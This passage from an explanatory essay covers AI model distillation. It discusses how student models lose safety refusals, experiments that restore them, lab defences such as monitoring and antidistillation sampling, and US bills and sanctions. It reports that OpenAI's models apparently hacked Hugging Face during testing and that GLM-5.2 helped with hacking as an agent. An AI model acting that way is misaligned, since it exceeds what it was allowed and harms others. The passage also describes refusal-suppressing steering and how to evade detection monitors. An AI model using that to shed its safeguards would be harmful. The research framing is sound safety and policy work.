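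The instruction is essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five ordinary answers to each prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the student refuses 40% of the time has about a 1% chance of being kept, so most of the remaining prompts are ones the student already handles safely. Qwen3 8B's score, an average of three rates of harmful answers and one rate of over-refusal, rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with this method but fell to 4.5% with the instruction.

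| Student | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | Average on four reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.2% → 9.6% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.5% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.1% → 78.4% |
| R1 student 7B | 57.0% → 40.2% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.2% → 69.6% |
| R1 student 8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.7% → 67.6% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to distillation, because they show students that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Lee and colleagues repaired these students afterwards with almost no loss in reasoning or increase in over-refusal. Even after the repair, however, the 8B student gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the prompts.

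Copying from a larger teacher had mixed results. The STAR-1 method, which uses 1,000 selected examples, made the 8B R1 student safer than ThinkSafe did. The student gave harmful answers to 21.3% of the HarmBench prompts, but it also refused 12% of the harmless prompts, and its reasoning average fell to 64.5%. SafeChain, which copies safe answers and reasoning traces from R1, raised Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%.

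Leaving the reasoning out of refusals was usually a mistake. When Lee and colleagues removed reasoning traces from refusals but kept them in other answers, the 7B R1 student's combined score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model's reasoning habits.

### Changing only fifty tokens

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) make a teacher from the student by adding a refusal direction to its internal state. König and colleagues had used the same kind of direction to suppress refusals. For Qwen2.5 7B, steering reduced the average attack success rate across seven safety tests to zero. A system prompt forbidding harmful content left the rate at 4.5%, almost the same as without the prompt.

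The steered teacher is useless as an assistant because it refuses nearly everything. When asked who Larry Page is, a steered Llama 3.2 3B replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal or harmful activities. A student that copied all of the teacher's behaviour would be useless too, so Li and colleagues train the student on the probabilities of only 50 tokens.

To choose them, they have the steered teacher refuse 160 harmless requests, then compare its probabilities with the unsteered model's at the first few tokens of each refusal. The 200 tokens that steering favours most at each position get a vote, and the 50 with the most votes form the set $S$. It includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful" as well as ordinary refusal openings. The student then writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and training reduces this loss at each token:

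$$L_S = \sum_{v\in S} p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

This is the KL divergence with the student's probabilities first, restricted to $S$.

| Student | Average attack success | Average general ability | Refusals of 805 ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.4% → 2.7% |
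| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.6% → 1.2% |

The Qwen students clearly improved, but Llama 3 8B hardly changed. The refusal figures come from searching answers to ordinary requests for refusal phrases, so they could miss over-refusal on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

The safety and ability figures also come from models that always chose their most likely token. When the models sampled from their full probabilities, Llama 3.2 3B's ability score fell from 60.1 to 55.6 after the training, and its score on difficult maths fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. SafeSteer can therefore reduce ability more than the table shows.

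A poor choice of tokens can also make the student much less safe. When Li and colleagues used the unsteered Llama 3 8B to write the answers for token selection, the selected tokens were mostly formatting, such as blank lines. The student learned to insert paragraph breaks instead of refusing, and the success rate of attacks on it in JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

### Why copied refusals tend to cost more

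A student trained on another model's refusals has to learn that model's wording along with the decision to refuse. Lee and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict, to measure how unfamiliar the wording was. For Qwen3 1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on its own refusals and 7.35 on STAR-1's, which correspond to average losses of 0.44 and 1.99 per token. Much of the training signal from the copied refusals probably went into changing how the student writes.

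They also give a mathematical reason to prefer the student's own refusals. Let $p$ be the original student's probabilities for complete answers to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the share of its answers that the safety classifier accepts. Let $p^+$ contain only the accepted answers, in their original proportions. Any new behaviour $r$ that produces only accepted answers then satisfies

$$\text{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \text{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

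If the classifier accepts 40% of the student's answers, the first term is 0.92 whichever refusals are used. The second term is zero only if the student keeps its own accepted answers in their original proportions. Using another model's refusals normally increases this term. ThinkSafe's instruction also shifts the proportions, so Lee and colleagues can prove an advantage over an outside teacher only when that shift is small enough. The equation measures how much the student has to change but doesn't measure how safe it becomes.

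Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size, Qwen3 1.7B and the 1.5B R1 student, on each other's data, generated with the same instruction. The R1 student's combined safety score improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 from training on its own refusals, but its reasoning got worse. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The exchanged data probably included answers to harmless prompts, so the refusals may not have caused all of that loss.

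Copied refusals can therefore make a student at least as safe as refusals it writes itself, but they are more likely to damage something else. All three self-distillation methods assume that the student can already refuse when prompted to, so a student that starts from a pretrained model without safety training may first have to learn from another model's plain refusals.

### Repair during distillation or afterwards

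None of these experiments adds safety examples while a student is learning new skills from another teacher, so they don't show whether it is better to repair refusals during distillation or afterwards. Repairing them afterwards has an advantage, because any later training on harmless answers could undo the repair.

A second reason comes from a variant of ThinkSafe that keeps the student's probabilities on harmless prompts close to their original values. It made Qwen3 0.6B both safer and better at reasoning than ordinary ThinkSafe did. But a developer who is still teaching the student to code wants its answers to harmless prompts to change, so this variant is better used after distillation is complete.

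The repair can be quick. ThinkSafe took about three hours for Qwen3 0.6B on two data-centre GPUs, including generating the data. On-policy self-distillation took 37 hours and reached nearly the same safety score.

### Whether this works for larger models

The evidence goes somewhat beyond very small models. SafeSteer tested no models above 8 billion parameters, and Qin and colleagues used no student models above that size, but Lee and colleagues also applied ThinkSafe to Qwen3 14B and 32B. Average harmfulness fell from 17.4 to 3.0 in the 14B model and from 19.7 to 5.6 in the 32B model, while reasoning scores changed by less than half a point in both. These are good results, but frontier models are much larger.

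The kind of test may matter more than the size of the model. ThinkSafe's safety tests use single prompts. A repaired student might pass them and still help with hacking when it works as an agent, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

### A checklist for a willing developer

Preserving the safeguards depends on the developer wanting them. A competitor that deletes refusals from its training data has little reason to put them back. For a developer who wants a safe student, the experiments suggest the following steps.

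| Step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Keep a copy of the student from before distillation and test both versions | Only the teacher is available for comparison |
| Remove borderline discussions from any copied refusals | Harmful answers rise although the training data look safe |
| Have the student write refusals under an explicit instruction, then filter them | The filter rejects many of them, or most surviving prompts are ones the student already refused |
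| Keep reasoning traces in the refusals of a reasoning model | Maths scores fall after safety training |
| Include the student's own answers to harmless prompts | The student starts refusing harmless requests that look dangerous |
| In on-policy training, keep the teacher frozen | Failures rise as training continues |
| If training only selected tokens, read the list | It contains blank lines instead of words used in refusals |
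| Repair last, then test every language, prompt format and sampling setting that customers will use | The student does well only in English, in chat format or at temperature zero |

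## What labs and governments can do to limit distillation

Developers will repair a student model's refusals only if they want it to be safe. A lab can try to stop a company that opens accounts under false names from collecting its model's answers, or to make those answers less useful for training. A government can punish the company or restrict its supply of chips. Labs and officials designed most of these measures to protect American companies' revenue and their lead over China, so it isn't clear that any of them would make a student model safer.

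### Identity checks and traffic monitoring

A lab can ask for a company registration, a named contact or an identity document before it sells large-scale access, and it can require resellers to do the same. These checks make it harder to use a false name and easier to prove a contract claim.

Honest customers lose some time and privacy to identity checks. A large company can send its papers in an afternoon, but a student or an exiled journalist may have no suitable document, or may have good reasons not to give one to an AI company. Anthropic limits this burden by aiming its checks at accounts that seem to come from countries it doesn't serve.

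Once an account is open, the lab can watch how the customer uses it. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell labs to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic, new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and usage on the scale of a large company. Legitimate customers can show all of these patterns. A start-up may use its whole allowance on the day it launches a product. A team testing a model's safety may send thousands of variations on one prompt, a pattern Anthropic also uses to recognise distillation campaigns.

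Even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers, because distillers are rare. If a share $r$ of accounts belongs to distillers, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those accounts and a share $f$ of honest ones, the chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is

$$P = \frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose 1,000 of a lab's million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they aren't especially pessimistic. The detector flags 900 accounts belonging to distillers and 4,995 belonging to honest customers, so $P$, the share of flagged accounts that belong to distillers, is about 15%. A lab that closed every flagged account would mostly be closing honest customers' accounts. It would make far fewer mistakes if it acted only on groups of linked accounts and had a person check the evidence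 first.

### Showing less of the reasoning

Labs can also withhold the text that is most useful for training. OpenAI and Anthropic both show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* A student model learns to reproduce the text it is given, so one trained on summaries learns to write summaries and gets much less practice at the intermediate steps, including the false starts and corrections that make a full trace instructive.

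In October 2026 Anthropic added preserved thinking, a feature that stops customers from changing a conversation's history. It also separated its models from one another more strictly, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

These restrictions also hurt honest customers. Someone who gets a wrong answer can't check the full reasoning for the mistake, and a summary may leave out the step where it happened. Outside researchers who study whether a model's reasoning reveals bad intentions lose much of their material. Developers who edit a conversation's history for ordinary reasons, such as shortening it, have to find another way. A lab could give full traces to customers it has vetted, although that would favour large companies and well-known universities.

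### Altering the answers

The agencies also recommend that labs "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling*, by Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), describes one way to do this. The teacher still samples tokens to which it assigns a high probability, but it favours those that would most harm a student's training.

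Like antidistillation fingerprinting, the method uses a small model, called the proxy, as a stand-in for the unknown student. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a task that the lab wants to protect, such as maths. The lab computes the gradient $g=\nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once. This is the direction in which a change to the weights makes the proxy worse at maths fastest. For every possible next token $v$, after a prompt and partial answer $x$, the lab then computes

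$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\,\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. The result is positive if a version of the proxy that is slightly worse at maths would be more likely to write $v$. It also approximates something more useful, which is how much the proxy's maths loss would rise if the proxy took a small training step on $v$. Both quantities are the inner product of the same two gradients, so either can stand in for the other. Working out the training effect directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. The formula needs only two runs of the proxy for each token that the teacher writes.

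The teacher then draws its next token from adjusted probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose at $\tau=1$ the teacher gives one token 60% and another 40%, and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.2 for the first and +0.2 for the second. The two tokens become almost equally likely. A token with a probability near zero would stay near zero even with the same +0.2 bonus, which is why the text can still read normally.

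Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, the last two with 3 billion parameters each. The teacher could still solve 70% of maths problems while writing traces that left the student worse at maths than before distillation. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature had the same effect on the student, but only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%.

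According to Libon and colleagues, the defence lowers the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%. If the teacher's accuracy falls to 70%, it makes more than twice as many mistakes as before, which few customers would accept from a model they use for accounting or medicine. Libon and colleagues also show that whether the defence works at all depends on how many queries and prompts the distiller can afford and on what the lab's interface permits.

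A lab could spare most customers by altering answers only for accounts it suspects. But with the hypothetical detector above, about 85% of the accounts that received worse answers would belong to honest customers. Unlike customers whose accounts are closed, they wouldn't know to appeal, and they might put subtly worse code into use. Of all the labs' options, secretly altering answers seems the hardest to justify without very strong evidence against the account.

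Some evidence suggests that the labs' defences are working. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. That month it released GLM-5.4, which is based on an older and smaller model. A person familiar with the matter blamed GLM-5.5's delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous account, and large models run late for many reasons.

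### Sharing information between labs

A distillation campaign that uses several American models may look small to each provider. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to compare records. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious place for the largest developers to do this.

Labs are also competitors, so they have to be careful about antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That should cover a list of network addresses or payment details connected with a distillation campaign. A 2015 law exempted companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" from antitrust law, but it lapsed for several weeks in 2025. A lab relying on it would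 also have to argue that ordinary-looking prompts from paid accounts count as indicators.

Labs would take a much bigger risk if they agreed on prices, common terms or which customers to refuse. A joint decision to cut off a company because it builds a rival model would look like a boycott. It is safer for each lab to receive the information and decide for itself. That would also protect honest customers, since a company wrongly flagged by one lab could otherwise lose access to every leading model at once.

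### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. Asia Times reported that Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models. The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and exploring ways to hold distillers accountable. According to The Next Web, it was a policy statement that imposed no sanctions, and it came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The State Department later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable that TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* describes as a global warning.

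Some critics of the memorandum want more action. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from IAPS, argues that the White House should link distillation to access to advanced chips and add specific ways to hold companies accountable.

Kratsios also made a safety argument, writing that distillation allows foreign companies to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted by ASIS International). The experiments support a weaker claim, that training on harmless answers often weakens refusals even when nobody intends it. None of the published tests of Chinese models shows that a lab removed refusals on purpose.

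### The bills in Congress

The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). According to FDD Action (2026), it would require the government to assess attacks on American closed models and publish a list of the attackers, and it would permit sanctions against them. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, introduced it on 15 April and tried to add it to a larger House bill in June through *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). He used "Theft" in the title both times, though some accounts call it the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act.

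The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, and IAPS gives the vote as 43 to 0. The bill still had not become law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

The bill before the U.S. Congress relies heavily on contracts to distinguish good distillation from bad. It treats training that follows the terms set by a closed model's owner as a "legitimate research method", fundamentally different from an attack. This is a reasonable way to protect a lab's licensed customers, but it also lets private companies influence what the government may punish, because a lab can reduce authorised training by tightening its terms. American courts may refuse to enforce some of those terms, and it would be odd if breaking them could still help put a foreign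 company on a sanctions list.

*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the bill but recommends changing it so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The bill targets foreign adversaries, so it would not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models.

Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a similar bill on 5 August with two colleagues. Their BLADE Act would have the government expose foreign distillers and work with companies on detection, and it would authorise export controls and financial sanctions (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The senators say attacks typically involve fraudulent credentials or evasion of technical controls, as well as breaches of terms of service. A law that covered only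 attacks involving such fraud or evasion would be much narrower than one that punished any breach of contract.

A third bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act from October, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It contains no sanctions. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. This definition may be the most useful part of the bill, because labs currently use "distillation attack" for everything from stolen credentials to breaches of their terms of service.

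### Sanctions and China's response

The United States seems not to have punished the accused companies in 2026, despite several chances to do so. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, whose members can't receive American technology without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance (The Express Tribune, 2026). By mid-October, according to Zhou, the government had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation.

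On 19 October the Treasury announced sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). They target five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing Google's secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). They are not sanctions for distillation.

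Under existing law, the government can sanction foreign companies for taking trade secrets. To use that law against a distiller, officials would have to treat what it took as a trade secret. That would be easier for hidden reasoning traces than for ordinary answers, as it would be in a trade secret lawsuit.

The measures that have taken effect apply whether or not a company distils. In October, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that computing power.

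China had already rejected the distillation accusations in July and September. After the October measures, its Ministry of Commerce promised to "take all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, but didn't say what those would be (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). In the same statement, the ministry asked Washington to use the two governments' dialogue on AI, so Beijing was still leaving room for a settlement.

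### Whether labs should get a right in their outputs

All three bills rely on the government to act, and none would let the Californian lab sue a company that had never accepted its terms. To allow such a suit, Congress would have to create a right like Europe's database right, but covering a model's answers. The arguments for that right would be much the same as those for the bills.

One argument for limiting distillation is that it lets rivals free-ride on research. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them once their market faltered. Companies do have less reason to pay for research that a rival can copy cheaply. But Harrigan also describes American companies as still spending enormous sums, so the harm is a prediction. Europe's experience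 with its database right isn't encouraging either, since the European Commission reviewed the right in 2005 and found no proof that it had led to the production of more databases.

Supporters also appeal to national security. FDD Action argues that Chinese companies use distillation to get around controls on chips, because copying an American model takes less computing power than building an equally good one. This is probably true up to a point, but Moonshot's worries about overseas data centres suggest that distillation replaces only part of the computing power the company needs.

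Sokhansanj answers that the real wrong is the fraud used to gain access. The law can punish a company for lying about its identity or using stolen keys, whatever it does with the outputs, without giving anyone control over text. A legal right in outputs would reach much further, and could apply to a developer that trained on public web pages containing AI text, as nearly every developer now does. Legislators would also have to decide whether the lab or its customers held the right.

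Sokhansanj thinks a new right would also hurt open models and competition. The White House accepts part of this argument. In July, while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Small developers rely on distillation most because they can't afford to create training data any other way. A new right would also invite Henderson and Lemley's charge of hypocrisy.

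A broad right to forbid training on a model's answers could hinder research on lost safeguards. Researchers trained student models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini and found that copied refusals could make the students less safe. If OpenAI could forbid such training, it would control some of the best evidence on whether its own safety argument is correct.

### Did DeepSeek distil very little?

When Sokhansanj wrote in July, sceptics could also use the public figures to make a good argument about scale. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic had disclosed in February. If the company that had most alarmed Washington needed so little from Claude, perhaps distillation didn't explain much of its success.

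Anthropic's September figure weakens that argument considerably, since it is about 80 times the earlier total and covers only two weeks of July. If the figure is correct, it is no longer fair to say that DeepSeek distils little.

The newer figure doesn't show how DeepSeek built its older models, because the July exchanges came too late to help train R1, V3 or the original V4. They might mean that DeepSeek had recently started distilling Claude on a large scale, or that Anthropic had become better at detecting it. The February figure covers only Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data, but they give no figure for that cost.

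Even if DeepSeek's distillation was large from the start, that would mainly strengthen the case for closing false accounts and punishing whoever opened them. It wouldn't show that developers who have never lied to a lab should need permission to train on AI-generated text.

### Which measures would address lost safeguards

A measure that works well against labs' loss of revenue can do nothing about the loss of safeguards in copies, and vice versa. Supporters of the bills often move quickly from the first problem to the second.

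| Measure | Likely effect on the student's ability | Likely effect on its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | Lower, if they keep the distiller out | None, or fewer refusals to copy |
| Summaries of reasoning | Lower on hard problems | None known |
| Antidistillation sampling | Lower on the task the lab chooses | Untested |
| Sanctions and chip licences | Slower progress | None |
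| Ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies | None | None, but the agencies avoid the risk |
| A right in outputs | Lower, where courts can enforce it | None |
| Safety tests before release | None | Direct, if failing has consequences |
| Permission to distil with safety conditions | Possibly higher | Direct, for developers who accept |

A less capable model can do less damage, so keeping distillers out has some safety value. Representative George Whitesides, the other sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that each month of delay is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs". Hansen makes a similar case for buying time. The benefit of delay depends on American labs using the time well, and stopping distillation would not have prevented Hansen's opening example, in which OpenAI's own models hacked the company Hugging Face during testing.

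Antidistillation sampling might have untried uses in safety. Savani and colleagues mention the poor transfer of safe behaviour as one reason for their method, but they tested it only on maths. The loss $\ell$ can measure almost any ability, so a lab could choose one that measures hacking, to make students worse at hacking but not at ordinary coding. Savani and colleagues also note that the method can be reversed to lower a loss. In principle, a lab could use this to favour tokens that make a student more likely to refuse dangerous requests. It would have to check that this worked for students that differ from its proxy model and didn't also make the teacher refuse more often.

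Testing models before release addresses the problem most directly, because it works regardless of where the training data came from. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent is equally dangerous whether it was distilled from another model or trained on examples its developer wrote by hand. The European Union's AI Act already takes this approach for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers who offer these models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks, even if they are based in Shenzhen. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group when its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. A distilled student might fall below that level and still be very capable, although the Commission can add such a model to the group on other grounds.

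Labs could also publish what they know. If Anthropic kept the student models from its own distillation research, it could publish their refusal rates from before and after training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run the study that Sokhansanj proposes. Either would cost far less than enforcing sanctions.

Some distillers would probably pay for permission. OpenAI has offered distillation as a service, as Savani and colleagues note, and a lab that sells one can set conditions. It could require the customer to test the student model before and after training, restore any refusals it lost and share the results. This wouldn't stop the Shenzhen company, but it would give an honest competitor a legal way to distil a model and a reason to keep the student's safeguards.
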